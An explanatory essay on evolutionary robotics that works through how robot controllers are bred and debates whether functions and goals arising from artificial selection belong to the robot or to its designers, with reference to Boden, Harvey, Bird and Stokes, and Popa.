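# Autonomy of machines whose functions emerge from evolutionary design

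## How a robot controller is evolved, and what autonomy and function mean

Evolutionary robotics develops robots' controllers, and sometimes their bodies, by a procedure modelled on natural selection. A controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A computer generates many controllers at random, tests each one in a real or simulated robot, and copies the best with small random changes. It then repeats the testing and copying for hundreds or thousands of generations. In most of this work the controller is a small artificial neural network, and nobody writes its steering rules.

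In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) trace the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too difficult to design by hand and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. The first experiments on robots followed in the early 1990s. The field has since served engineers who want simple yet efficient robots and biologists who want an evolving population they can manipulate.

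It also raises the philosophical question of whom a robot's goals belong to. A programmer who writes "turn towards the light" into a robot has clearly put that goal there. If the same behaviour appears after two hundred generations of random change and selection, the answer is less clear. Some hold that an evolved function belongs to the robot, some that the goal remains the designer's, and some that only systems which maintain themselves have goals of their own. The answer depends largely on what the breeding involves and on the meanings of "autonomy" and "function", which people in the debate use in several senses.

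### From genome to next generation

Breeding starts with a population of genomes, usually random. Each genome is a string of numbers or bits that encodes one controller. To test a genome, the computer decodes it into a neural network. Sensors activate the network's input neurons, and its output neurons drive the motors. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, eight bits of the genome encoded each weight, which was scaled to a value between −5 and +5. Network sizes vary a good deal. One robot that Floreano and Keller described had eight distance sensors wired to two output neurons, one for each wheel, while the network in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) has 1,417 parameters.

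Other kinds of controller would work too, but Doncieux and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolutionary robotics: what, why, and where to* that researchers prefer neural networks because they require few assumptions. They accept raw sensor readings, send low-level commands to the motors, and can approximate practically any mapping from one to the other. Networks with feedback connections also have an internal state, so the same reading can lead to different commands at different moments. This doesn't require the weights to change, and in the basic scheme they stay fixed throughout a robot's working life.

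The experimenter then puts the robot in its environment, real or simulated, lets it run for a set time, and scores its behaviour with a rule called the fitness function. Luck affects the score in any single trial, so experimenters usually run several. In *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, a robot's fitness was its average score over 25 trials. Other experimenters use the worst score, which favours reliable controllers over erratic ones that sometimes score very high.

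The computer then uses the scores to select which genomes to copy. Copying is deliberately imperfect. Each bit has a small chance of flipping or, if the genome consists of real numbers, the computer adds a little random noise. Many experimenters also pair genomes and recombine their parts. The copies make up the next generation, and the trials begin again.

An invented example shows one turn of the cycle; the robot, the genomes and the scores are made up for illustration. A two-wheeled robot has one light sensor on its left side and one on its right. Its controller has just two weights. Weight *a* links each sensor to the wheel on its own side, and weight *b*, the crossed connection, links each sensor to the opposite wheel. If the sensors read *L* and *R*, the wheel speeds are:

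left wheel = *aL* + *bR*

right wheel = *aR* + *bL*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (*b* − *a*)(*L* − *R*). When the light is to the left, *L* is larger than *R*, so if *b* is greater than *a*, the right wheel spins faster and the robot turns left, towards the light. Adding the lines gives (*a* + *b*)(*L* + *R*), so the robot drives forwards if *a* + *b* is positive and backwards if it is negative. The computer reads each weight's eight bits as a whole number *n* from 0 to 255 and scales it to −5 + 10*n*/255. The score is the number of seconds, out of sixty, that the robot spends on a lit patch of floor.

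| Genome | Bits (*a*, then *b*) | *a* | *b* | Behaviour | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01100110 11001100 | −1 | +3 | drives forwards, turns sharply towards the light | 31 | stays, yields one mutant |
| B | 11001100 10011001 | +3 | +1 | drives forwards, turns away from the light | 4 | drops out |
| C | 10011001 11001100 | +1 | +3 | drives forwards fast, turns gently towards the light | 22 | stays, yields one mutant |
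| D | 00110011 01100110 | −3 | −1 | backs away from the light | 3 | drops out |

The selection rule keeps the best two genomes and fills the empty places with one mutated copy of each. *Indirect genetic effects* used a similar scheme on a larger scale, keeping the ten best of twenty and adding ten mutants. Suppose one bit flips in each copy. In the copy of A, the third bit of *b* changes from 0 to 1, which raises *b* from 3 to about 4.3. The new robot turns more sharply and drives faster, and it scores 38. In the copy of C, the second bit of *a* changes from 0 to 1, which raises *a* from 1 to about 3.5. Now *a* exceeds *b*, so the robot veers away from the light and scores 5. If A and C repeat their earlier scores, the population's mean rises from 15 to 24 in one generation. At the next selection, A and its mutant survive and C's line ends, leaving only robots whose crossed connection is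 the stronger one, although nobody programmed that preference.

Real runs differ mainly in scale. In *The DrawBots*, Brown, Bigge and colleagues describe a University of Sussex project that evolved robots to draw on the floor with a pen. The project initially used 100 bit strings, a one per cent chance of mutation per bit, and 600 generations.

The comparison with nature has a limit that matters for the philosophical question, because a person writes the fitness function in the laboratory, whereas no one scores organisms in the wild. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, points out that the procedure models artificial selection, the kind farmers practise on cattle and wheat, and calls it "robot husbandry".

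### Explicit and implicit fitness functions

The experimenter can specify more or less of the robot's behaviour in the fitness function. Bird, Husbands and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit fitness functions in *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*. An explicit function rewards particular elements of behaviour that the experimenter chose in advance, such as driving in a straight line or reaching a high speed. An implicit one rewards completing a task and leaves the robot free to complete it in any way. For example, scoring a robot by the seconds it spends on a lit patch is implicit. An explicit version would award points for forward speed and for each turn towards the brighter side, so the experimenter would already have decided how the robot should reach the patch.

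The more variables and constraints a fitness function contains, the more explicit it is. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe this scale alongside two others that experimenters sometimes confuse with it. One concerns whether the function measures the workings of a behaviour, such as wheel speed, or its effects, such as distance covered. The other concerns whether the function uses information that only an outside observer has, or only data from the robot's own sensors.

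Experimenters choose implicit functions when they want to see what selection will produce without hints. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small wheeled robots called e-pucks, rewards only the time the robots spend over food. A bonus for sending a signal, or for approaching a partner, would have made signalling part of the objective, so the appearance of signalling would have shown very little. Bird and colleagues had a further reason, which was to place fewer constraints on the robot's autonomy. They treated an implicit function as the way to maximise that autonomy.

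That last step needs some care, because a function is implicit only about the particular things it leaves open. One of the Sussex functions rewarded robots for raising or lowering the pen shortly after the line detector under the robot changed state. Bird and colleagues class it as implicit because it left open what the drawings would look like, but it did specify when the pen should move. Even the most minimal function, such as time spent over food, fixes an outcome. It leaves the means open, and whether it leaves anything more open is disputed.

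### Offline and online, in two senses

Engineers distinguish offline from online evolution by when and where it happens. Silva and colleagues describe offline evolution as evolving controllers in simulation for a fixed number of generations, or until they perform well enough, and only then transferring them to real robots. In online evolution, the algorithm runs on the robots themselves while they carry out their tasks. Offline evolution is much more common because it usually takes less time and spares the hardware wear and damage. However, a controller that depends on quirks of the simulator may fail on a physical machine, a problem known as the "reality gap". Some early experimenters avoided simulators and evolved controllers on a real robot in the laboratory, which took up to ten days of continuous running. For the question of autonomy, evolution that stops before anyone puts the robot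 to use still counts as offline, whatever hardware it ran on.

In the argument about autonomy, "offline" and "online" mark a different contrast. Offline influence is influence on how a controller was made, and online control is control over what it does while running. A person steering a robot with a joystick has online control, whereas choosing the fitness function gives a person only offline influence. Brown and colleagues rely on this contrast, without using these terms, when they ask for "no strings attached" agency, meaning behaviour that no external agent or programmer imposes. Many evolved robots meet this standard, but a remote-controlled robot does not.

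The two senses of "online" need not coincide. A robot that evolves online in the engineers' sense may do so under a fitness function that its makers installed, which keeps selecting among its controllers after they have left. It is far from obvious whether that counts as online control in the philosophers' sense. A hand-programmed robot can also run for months without an operator, so freedom from online control does not by itself separate evolved machines from ordinary ones. The DrawBots definition must therefore rely on the phrase "or programmer" to separate them, and that phrase does so only if breeding a controller is different from imposing a behaviour on it.

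### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

In artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems to study life, writers have meant very different things by "autonomous". *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) sorts these uses into two families. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, and requires some capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment. Constitutive autonomy concerns how a system exists, and requires that it produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing. The paper divides the behavioural family into three kinds.

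The least demanding sense of autonomy is operation without ongoing human intervention. Rodney Brooks, who pioneered robots that react directly to their surroundings, used the word for machines with no tether that carry their power and computing on board. The physical DrawBot would pass a "no strings attached" test but fail Brooks's, because a desktop computer controlled it by radio. Others have applied the term even to a remotely operated Mars explorer. This usage also allows for a robot whose every response a programmer fixed beforehand. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano objected in their 2000 textbook that such a machine hardly deserves to be called autonomous, because the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour.

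A more ambitious usage ties autonomy to goals. Randall Beer defines an autonomous agent as an embodied system designed to satisfy "internal or external goals by its own actions", so its goals may come from someone else. Nolfi and Floreano expect autonomous systems to devise their own goals in surroundings they cannot fully predict. Most of the debate about evolved robots concerns the difference between these two definitions. Froese and colleagues advise readers to take talk of goals and purposes in this literature as loose metaphor, and they cite a definition under which a thermostat has an overriding concern with what to do next.

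In the remaining behavioural kind of autonomy, a system is robust and flexible enough to perform its task reliably in a real environment, despite disturbances. People who use the word this way often connect it with self-organisation. They adopted this usage largely because older robots, built around explicit symbols and plans, coped badly outside simplified settings.

All three allow the agent's identity to come from outside. In evolutionary robotics it always does, as Froese (2007) notes in *On the role of AI in the ongoing paradigm shift*, because the algorithm needs a unit to score and copy, and the experimenter chooses that unit.

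Constitutive autonomy requires a system to generate its own identity rather than receive it from outside. The idea comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark the system off as a unit from its surroundings. A living cell makes the membrane that holds its chemistry together, and if the chemistry stops, the cell soon ceases to exist. Varela later widened the idea to any system whose processes depend on one another for their own generation and together make it a recognisable unit, whether or not they synthesise anything physical. Froese and colleagues conclude that all current robots fail even this wider test, because a robot remains intact as a unit when it is switched off.

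Neither family satisfied Froese and colleagues. So many machines trivially meet the behavioural conditions that the word "autonomy" could lose its meaning, while the constitutive condition is precise but excludes nearly everything that artificial life researchers have built. They proposed treating the two as separate dimensions. Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. Strictly, a system either has constitutive autonomy or lacks it, although the philosopher Mark Bickhard allows degrees in how far a system contributes to its own persistence.

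### Two meanings of function

A causal-role function is what a part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Pumping is the heart's function because it contributes to the circulation of the blood, however hearts came about. In the invented robot above, the crossed connection contributes to the capacity to approach light. An engineer can work this out from the wiring and the two equations alone.

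A trait's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why earlier copies of the trait were selected, so it depends on history. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but ancestral hearts spread because they pumped, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. By this definition, the crossed connection in genome A has no function in the first generation, when it is a random string that happens to work. Its descendants have one two hundred generations later, because the robots that carried it reached the light and the computer copied them for the time they spent there. If an engineer typed the same weights into a new robot, the connection would have the same causal roles without that history of selection.

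Both definitions apply fairly easily to an evolved controller, but neither covers who owns the function. The middle sort of behavioural autonomy, which involves goals, seems to require that ownership. No one disputes that an evolved robot can operate without supervision, or that it does not build and repair itself as a cell does. The dispute is over whether its goals are its own, given that other people bred its controller for a criterion they chose.

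## The case that evolved functions belong to the robot

People who credit an evolved robot with goals of its own usually start by arguing that nobody wrote the steering rules in its controller, so the steering cannot simply be somebody else's. Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands, the engineers at the University of Sussex who did most to make that idea plausible, were trying to solve a practical problem. In the early 1990s, they believed that robots were becoming too complicated for people to design.

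### Why the Sussex group bred its controllers

Rodney Brooks at MIT was then building robots from layers of simple behaviours. He wired each layer by hand from sensor to motor and debugged it before adding the next. Each new layer could interfere with the earlier ones, either directly or by changing how the robot moved through its surroundings. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) warned that the difficulty of design could grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules can interact in ten pairs and ten modules in forty-five, not counting interactions among three or more. Harvey and his colleagues expected evolution to replace design by hand.

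Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, observed that insects coordinate sensing and movement with remarkably few nerve cells, though the dynamics of those cells are intricate. Engineers normally manage complexity by splitting a system into nearly separate parts, but the Sussex group saw no evidence that this method could produce controllers like those of insects. Evolution can design a controller without such a split, because it requires only a way to judge how well a robot has performed a task, which is generally easier than specifying how the robot should do it.

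The same reasoning made the group wary of building its own assumptions into the genome. Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, objected that ready-made commands favour some solutions over others, so "human designers' prejudices" enter the controller before evolution has begun. They preferred, for technical reasons, to let mutation work on neurons and connections, the smallest pieces available. Small pieces give selection a smoother route from poor controllers to good ones, and they let the experimenter add noise at many points, which smooths the route further. The choice also matters for ownership, because the fewer ready-made pieces there are, the less of the finished mechanism anyone can trace to a designer's idea of how to perform the task.

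People still designed part of the system, and the group did not claim otherwise. In the main experiment of 1993, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands chose the sensors, the neurons' thresholds, the amount of noise and the strength of every connection. Evolution determined how many extra neurons the network had, which neurons connected to which, and the width and angle of the robot's two light receptors. Looking back on the programme in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey described the human contribution as the mapping from genome to nervous system and the process that allocates fitness scores.

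Husbands and his co-authors defined an autonomous agent fairly modestly, as "a self-governing system that makes its own way in the world", with no hidden leads or radio links to an operator. Harvey wanted robots to "do their own thing" without the experimenter adjusting them internally. Taken literally, the ban on leads would exclude the robot in the group's best-known experiment, which hung from a motorised frame while a nearby computer ran its network. The definition makes more sense as a requirement that no person steer the robot. This robot met that requirement because its cables connected its body to its controller, not to a human operator.

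### Boden's three dimensions

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, offered a finer measure than the absence of an operator. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Sussex, started from two intuitions that pull in opposite directions. One is that a creature has less autonomy the more its environment determines its responses. The other, common among the builders of insect-like robots, is that a machine following an internal plan is a mere puppet. She reconciled them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions:

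- whether the creature responds directly to its present surroundings, or through inner mechanisms that its own past has partly shaped;
- whether its controlling mechanisms are self-generated or externally imposed;
- whether it can reflect on those mechanisms, or selectively modify them, in the light of wider interests or the problem at hand.

The hypothetical light-seeking robot, with its two fixed weights, scores poorly on Boden's criterion of directness. Its wheel speeds depend only on the two light readings at that instant, so a robot that has circled for an hour responds exactly like one just switched on. Two hundred generations of evolution do not raise the score, because Boden takes a creature's innate mechanisms as given and asks what the individual's own experience adds. A network with feedback connections would score slightly better, because its response would also depend on its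 internal state.

The robot does much better on the origin of its mechanisms. Boden explains self-generation by contrasting behaviour that emerges from self-organising processes with behaviour that somebody "deliberately prefigured" in the design. Nobody prefigured the strong crossed connection. But the process that produced it ran in a computer across a whole population, so the "self" in "self-generated" is not quite the individual robot. Emergence also occurs without evolution. Boden's leading example is Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, the Boids, which follow three rules he wrote: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the neighbours' average velocity, and move towards the middle of the group. The Boids flock and flow around obstacles, although no rule specifies flocking. If behaviour counts as self-generated whenever the rules don't specify it, some behaviour of hand-programmed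 systems also counts.

The robot has no capacity for reflection, since it cannot alter its weights during a trial, let alone consider whether light is worth seeking. Boden noted that a genetic algorithm, the program that does the mutating and selecting, modifies a system selectively, and she allowed that something broadly similar may happen in human minds. But she distinguished this from conscious deliberation, which many people regard as the crux of human autonomy. She called artificial ants "irrelevant" to that subject and found older AI programs, with their explicit plans, more helpful.

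Boden described the Sussex work with interest. In some simulations, robots that did not need their whiskers lost the connections to them, and their eyes took over the neurons. She explained that people call such machines autonomous because their structure suits the problems they meet, whereas a traditional robot runs software imposed by "some alien (human) hand". She did not say that evolved robots have goals of their own. Her essay defended human dignity against the fear that a science of machines would explain it away. According to Baxter's (2008) summary, her later paper on the word "autonomy" again gave no hard and fast definition and related the idea to independence and self-organisation. A defender of evolved robots can use her scheme to argue that breeding a controller counts towards autonomy, but only in one of three respects.

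### Behaviour that nobody imposed

The DrawBots project relied almost entirely on the robots' independence from their programmers. In *Fractal Drawings*, Bird and Stokes looked for the minimal conditions for creativity. They treated novelty and agency as necessary, and deliberately set a low standard for agency. Behaviour had to be "not imposed by an external agent or programmer", but it did not need to involve intention, deliberation or thought. They acknowledged that this standard might be too low, but defended it as a starting point for investigation, much as cognitive scientists often begin by asking what a phenomenon minimally requires.

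A remote-controlled robot fails the test for autonomy because an operator chooses each of its turns. An evolved robot has no operator, but it must also be free of a programmer's control, which is a harder test. Bird and Stokes think evolved robots pass it because evolution assembles the controller from low-level pieces and may exploit features of the robot and its arena that the experimenters never noticed. The fitness function selects among finished behaviours but doesn't specify how to produce them, much as a theatre director can audition actors until one makes her laugh without telling any of them how to be funny.

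Harvey strengthens the case by pointing out that no individual robot receives feedback on how much fitness it is accumulating, so later generations succeed only if they inherit a tendency to behave in ways that earn it. The computer uses the experimenter's fitness function to select which controllers to copy, but the controllers have no access to it. If the experimenter deleted the function after the last generation, the robot would behave exactly as before.

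Bird and Stokes readily admitted that their robots did nothing resembling judging their marks. Each robot saw the marks only through a line detector two millimetres square, and simply reacted to them. Bird and Stokes therefore planned to evolve a preference for fractal patterns, which look alike at different magnifications. They realised that if they wired in a finished fractal detector, critics could say that the robots still evaluated nothing. The less they processed the camera image in advance, the better their claim that the robots were, to some extent, determining the criteria themselves. On this view, a robot's ownership of its functions grows with the amount of work that the designer leaves to evolution. That ownership is never complete in the fractal scheme, because the experimenters decided that fractals would earn fitness.

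Paul Brown, the project's artist, spent about three decades trying to escape his personal style by making art with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. He found this hard. According to Brown and colleagues, he came to see his faith in programming languages as "hopelessly naive", and the project began when he asked whether a process without a signature could evolve if nobody could design one. Boden's *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art* gives reasons both for believing and for doubting that evolution could remove the signature altogether.

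### The argument from selected effects

The fact that nobody imposed the steering on the robot shows at most that it does not belong to someone else. To show that it is the robot's own, a defender needs to explain how something can have a function that no person gave it. Philosophers of biology have developed such an explanation for organs.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. This account fits the heart, but it covers too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking gas hose that knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. Wright's account would wrongly make knocking people out the leak's function, because that is why the leak is still there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying function to a history of copying and selection, which a single leak does not have. Neander's version concerned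 natural selection among organisms. Justin Garson has since widened the idea to any activity that helped a trait reproduce, or merely persist, better than its rivals in a population. His version covers connections between brain cells that survive while others disappear, and its wording does not require the selection to be natural.

Applied to the crossed connection in the light-seeking robot, the argument runs as follows:

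1. A part has the function of doing something if earlier copies of the part did it, and if their doing it helps to explain why those copies spread through a population at the expense of rivals.
2. Genomes in artificial evolution form such a population, since they compete for a limited number of places in the next generation.
3. In earlier generations, a crossed connection stronger than the uncrossed one turned robots towards the light.
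4. Turning towards the light kept those robots on the lit patch for longer, and for that reason the computer copied their genomes in preference to others.
5. The crossed connection in a robot of the latest generation therefore has the function of turning it towards the light.
6. This explanation refers to the connection's effects and its history, and at no point to what anybody intended. The function therefore belongs to the robot, of which the connection is a part, and not to the designer.

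Not everyone accepts that the theory extends so far, and the philosopher Popa rejects selected effects for artificial life altogether. Even if it does, the claim about why the connection spread still needs checking, because the connection both turns the robot and adds to its forward speed. In the invented population, genomes B and C separate the two effects. Their weights have the same sum, so the same light drives both robots forward equally fast, but the uncrossed connection is stronger in B and the crossed connection is stronger in C. B scored 4 and C scored 22, so the difference came from turning. It is less clear which effect helped the improved copy of genome A, because its mutation made the robot both turn more sharply and drive faster, and no other genome in the population separates those advantages.

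Real controllers are harder to interpret, as the 1993 experiment shows. Cliff and his colleagues simulated a robot with six touch sensors and two light receptors in a round arena with black walls. The fitness function rewarded time spent at or near the centre and did not refer to vision. They evolved eight separate populations for a hundred generations each. In such batches, three to five populations typically did only moderately better than random controllers, while the rest scored close to the maximum. The fittest robot drove to the centre and spun there.

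Cliff and colleagues analysed the robot's network and found that the robot guided itself by vision alone. A robot that sees the walls in time does not need touch sensors, and in this one a neuron that began as the input for a touch sensor was helping to process visual signals. A selected-effect theorist can call it a visual neuron that works well, whereas someone who took functions from the designers' plan would have to call it a touch neuron that had stopped working.

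The experiment establishes the neuron's causal role, but its selected effect is only probable. Cliff and his colleagues worked out what the neuron did in the finished network. To show that it spread because it helped the robot to see, they would have needed to find the mutation that reassigned it and compare robots with and without that mutation. The mutation might have spread only because it shared a genome with a more useful one. This is a real possibility under strong selection, and the experiment also carried the best genome over unchanged in every generation.

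The claim that functions do not depend on intentions has better support. Harvey describes an experimenter who wants robots to cross a crowded floor without collisions and rewards them for the distance they travel. The robots typically evolve to spin rapidly in tight circles, which covers distance without hitting anything. The connections that produce the spinning spread because of it, so spinning is their selected effect, even though the experimenter wanted something else. The robots would be faulty if functions depended on intentions, but on the selected-effect account nothing in them is faulty and the experimenter needs a different fitness function. However, the example separates the function only from what the designer wanted, because the rule that rewarded distance was still the designer's.

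### From function to goal

Even a sound argument that the robot has functions would not show that it has goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it does not try to keep anyone alive. When the body needs more blood, nerves and hormones speed the heart up, so the system that adjusts to the need is much larger than the heart. The crossed connection is similar. It multiplies a signal by a fixed number and passes it on, and it would do the same if the robot were driving into a wall.

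Having a goal requires two things beyond having a function. First, the goal must belong to a whole agent, whereas functions generally belong to parts. Second, the agent must behave in a goal-directed way. Ernest Nagel and other philosophers of science called a system goal-directed if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and if it corrects its course when disturbed. A robot can have both properties even if none of its neurons does.

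Husbands and his co-authors evolved a network to control a robot that hung from a frame and used a camera. The network received only three small patches of the camera's view. They ran the evolution on the real machine, and each generation took about an hour and a half. The starting population was copies of one random controller, which the experimenters had picked because its behaviour looked vaguely interesting. They first rewarded closeness to a wall covered in white paper. Then they replaced the paper with a narrow target and scored each controller on the worst of its four trials, measuring the robot's distance from the target twenty times per trial. Six generations later, they had a controller that approached the target.

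Husbands and colleagues then tested the controller under conditions in which it had not evolved. It coped with widely different starting positions, new target locations, smaller targets, targets of other shapes, and even moving targets. A memorised route could not explain this performance, which is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in Nagel's sense.

Flexible pursuit can come from hand wiring as easily as from selection, so it is not evidence that breeding was necessary. Harvey describes a toy vehicle, devised by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, that has almost the same crossed circuit as the invented robot and will chase a moving lamp. Anyone can build it in an afternoon. For a defender of evolved goals, selection adds a fact about which end the flexibility serves.

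A later stage of the experiment with the suspended robot shows why that fact might be needed. The experimenters rewarded the robot for approaching a white triangle and penalised it for approaching a white rectangle. The evolved robot rotated until two patches of its visual field differed and then drove straight ahead, so it fixed on the triangle's sloping edge. From its behaviour alone, an observer could say that it was seeking triangles or sloping edges. The history of selection supports the first description, because the score depended on distance from the triangle and following the edge helped only because it led there. The defender can use this history to distinguish the robot's goal from its means of reaching it, but cannot do so from the circuit diagram.

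Harvey also makes the broader claim that Darwinian evolution shows how a "want" can come from an "is", though philosophers distrust arguments that derive an "ought" from an "is". Blind variation and selection produced organisms with needs, and with behaviour that tends to satisfy them, without a mind planning either. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, lend this some support. They reject the view, popular among some recent writers on organisms, that natural selection and physiological mechanisms cannot explain goal-directed activity. If they are right, goal-directed activity in organisms needs no further ingredient that an evolved machine would have to lack. But their subject is organisms, and they doubt that "agency" is a useful concept for evolutionary biology at all, so their paper gives little support for applying the concept to robots.

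Harvey's organisms also differ from a laboratory robot. In his account, wants arise because fitness depends on finding nutrients and avoiding harm, so the behaviour that selection favours is also good for the creature. The light-seeking robot gains nothing from light except a score. Harvey uses words like "goals" and "desires" for living creatures whose primary goal is survival, and extends them to artificial ones only "cautiously". Husbands and his co-authors suggested making foraging a survival test, in which a robot must find energy to keep running and only those that last long enough get to breed. This would narrow the gap because the robot would need what it sought, although the experimenters would still have chosen that need.

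### From goal to autonomy

A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees even when the night is cold or a window is open. In Nagel's sense it pursues a modest goal, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. The householder chose the temperature and the manufacturer chose the mechanism, so an obvious suggestion is that a machine is autonomous only if nobody chose its goal or its mechanism.

Gluing a thermostat's dial in place lets it run for years without a householder's instructions, but doesn't make it more autonomous. A thermostat can also be made without a manufacturer's plan. Suppose an engineer breeds heater controllers for two hundred generations, scoring them by how close they keep the temperature to twenty degrees. The resulting thermostat has parts with selected-effect functions. It pursues an end flexibly, nobody steers it, and nobody specified how it works. It passes Bird and Stokes's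 test as well as the evolved robots do, but it still seems odd to call it autonomous.

Bird and Stokes could accept this result, since they never meant their thin condition to be a full account of agency. Boden's dimensions allow a more natural answer. The bred thermostat is more autonomous than the one from the shop only in the origin of its mechanism. It is no more autonomous in the other two respects, because it responds only to the present temperature and cannot revise anything about itself. The same is true of the two-weight light-seeker, which differs little from the bred thermostat except that its body moves. To have more than a trace of autonomy, a robot would need responses shaped by its own past experience and some capacity to change what directs it. Evolution could in principle produce both, but an evolved robot may have neither.

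The engineer still chooses the temperature, just as the experimenter chose the lit patch, and a defender must explain why this does not make the goal theirs. The best reply is that no creature chooses the criterion by which selection shapes it. Birds did not choose to be selected for raising chicks, yet people regard a bird's efforts to feed its young as the bird's own. It also does not seem to matter whether a person set the criterion. Shepherds had their own reasons for breeding collies to herd, yet a collie that rounds up ducks in a park with no shepherd around is doing what it wants. Likewise, the fitness function being written by an experimenter does not by itself prevent the robot from having a purpose of its own.

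The comparison with the collie shows that a creature's goal can originate outside it and still be its own, but not that an evolved robot is such a creature. The collie's ancestors were already hungry, fearful and fond of company when people began to breed them, and shepherds redirected those wants. The robot's line began with random numbers and had no earlier wants to redirect.

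## The case that the goals remain the designer's

A line of controllers that begins with random numbers gets most of its direction from a scoring rule written by a person. On similar grounds, Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, concludes that the autonomy of artificial creatures works as "an extension of agency in humans". Popa is arguing against a common assumption in artificial life, that the autonomy of machines and that of animals are the same kind of thing and differ at most in degree. Researchers in the field often build autonomous machines in the hope of learning about autonomy in general, including that of animals, which makes sense only if this assumption is true.

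Her argument concerns behavioural autonomy in the sense that involves goals, and it has three steps:

1. If the autonomy of artificial systems and that of organisms differ only in degree, similar types of explanation should be available for the behaviour of both.
2. Evolutionary history explains the functions of an organism's behaviour. It cannot explain those of an artificial system's behaviour, because artificial systems have no evolutionary history.
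3. The two kinds of autonomy therefore differ in more than degree.

Popa's model of a good explanation is the selected-effect theory. A butterfly has a colour pattern that deters predators because earlier butterflies with that pattern survived, and this explanation doesn't involve anyone's plans. But she thinks an explanation of what a machine's behaviour is for has to include what the researchers wanted. The machine may set itself smaller goals as it deals with its surroundings, but the experimenter sets the ultimate ones. Popa considers causal-role functions, which would treat butterflies and machines alike, but rejects them because that theory drops purposes altogether and so can't account for goals.

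The argument is valid, but its first step is more questionable than it looks. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, recalls a stock example from the literature on functions, a lion that forms by chance from the molecules in a swamp and is indistinguishable from other lions. Because this lion has no evolutionary history, some selected-effect theorists accept that her heart has no function. It is much harder to accept that, when she stalks an antelope, she is autonomous in a different sense from the lion beside her. A creature's history may determine what its parts are for without determining whether it has goals, but Popa's argument requires history to determine both.

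### Selection inside a program

The argument depends mainly on the claim that artificial systems have no evolutionary history. Evolved controllers are the obvious counterexample, and Popa discusses evolutionary algorithms, beginning with Karl Sims, who bred computer images in 1991. In each generation a person picked the pictures they found pleasing or interesting, and the program bred the next generation from those. Nobody could explain why the surviving images look as they do without mentioning that person's taste. She thinks automatic selection changes little, since somebody still decided what the algorithm would select for.

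Her reply to the general case is that a programmer's criterion, and everything that follows from it, is part of the programmer's design. She says a trait spreads in the computer because it matches the criterion, not because some effect of the trait enabled entities of that type to persist. At most, the programmer has simulated an environment in which the trait matters, and the selected entities are "mimicking the specific behavior, rather than behaving autonomously themselves".

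The contrast does not hold for the light-seeking robot. Its ancestors met the criterion because the crossed connection had turned them towards the lit patch, so matching the criterion and persisting through an effect were the same event. The two would be separate if the programmer had kept every genome whose crossed weight was the larger, without running the robots. The connection would then have spread whatever it did to the steering. Some fitness functions are closer to that case than others, but the ones that reward an outcome differ greatly from it.

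The charge of mimicry has a similar problem. The computer really does copy some genomes and erase others, even when the arena is simulated. At Sussex, the robot that hung from a frame approached a real target in a real room, without any simulation. Such a robot might still be mimicking action for the sake of a goal of its own, but whether it really acts for such a goal is the point in dispute. Popa also writes that traits in artificial life do not come from blind variation. That is true of a hand-designed machine, but mutation in the breeding cycle is random. Controllers bred over hundreds of generations have variation, inheritance and differential copying, and it is hard to see what more an evolutionary history requires.

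Defenders of the autonomy of evolved robots can cite Basl, who argues in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that selection processes other than natural selection, such as artificial breeding and computer simulations, can give a thing purposes. But Basl also thinks that ordinary design can do this, so that a clock has the end of telling the time, and that artefacts can have goods of their own. If even a clock has purposes, two hundred generations of selection do not set the robot apart from machines designed in the ordinary way.

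A weaker form of Popa's argument can survive without its premise. Turning towards the light spread because robots scored points for time on the lit patch, and they scored points for that because an experimenter wanted robots that go there. The butterfly's pattern spread because of the eyesight and appetite of birds, which nobody arranged in order to get patterned butterflies. So the evolved robot does have an evolutionary history, but that history began with a human purpose. This is a real difference between the robot and the butterfly, though it doesn't yet show that the purpose remains the experimenter's.

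### Cows and watermelons

People have also bred farm animals for human purposes. Kingma discusses the Holstein, a dairy cow bred to produce far more milk than a calf could drink and, a vet told her, "to the brink of physiological collapse". She argues that this yield has a biological function for the cow as well as being useful to the farmer, because Holsteins have outcompeted other cattle by enlisting human help. Enlisting other species is common in nature. Flowers attract bees with nectar, and aphids feed ants a sweet discharge in return for protection. Nobody thinks nectar lacks a biological function just because bees did the selecting. On her account, the function of a Holstein's milk is to attract human protection and help with reproduction. She adds that, from the cows' point of view, they domesticated *Homo sapiens* and bred it to digest milk in adulthood.

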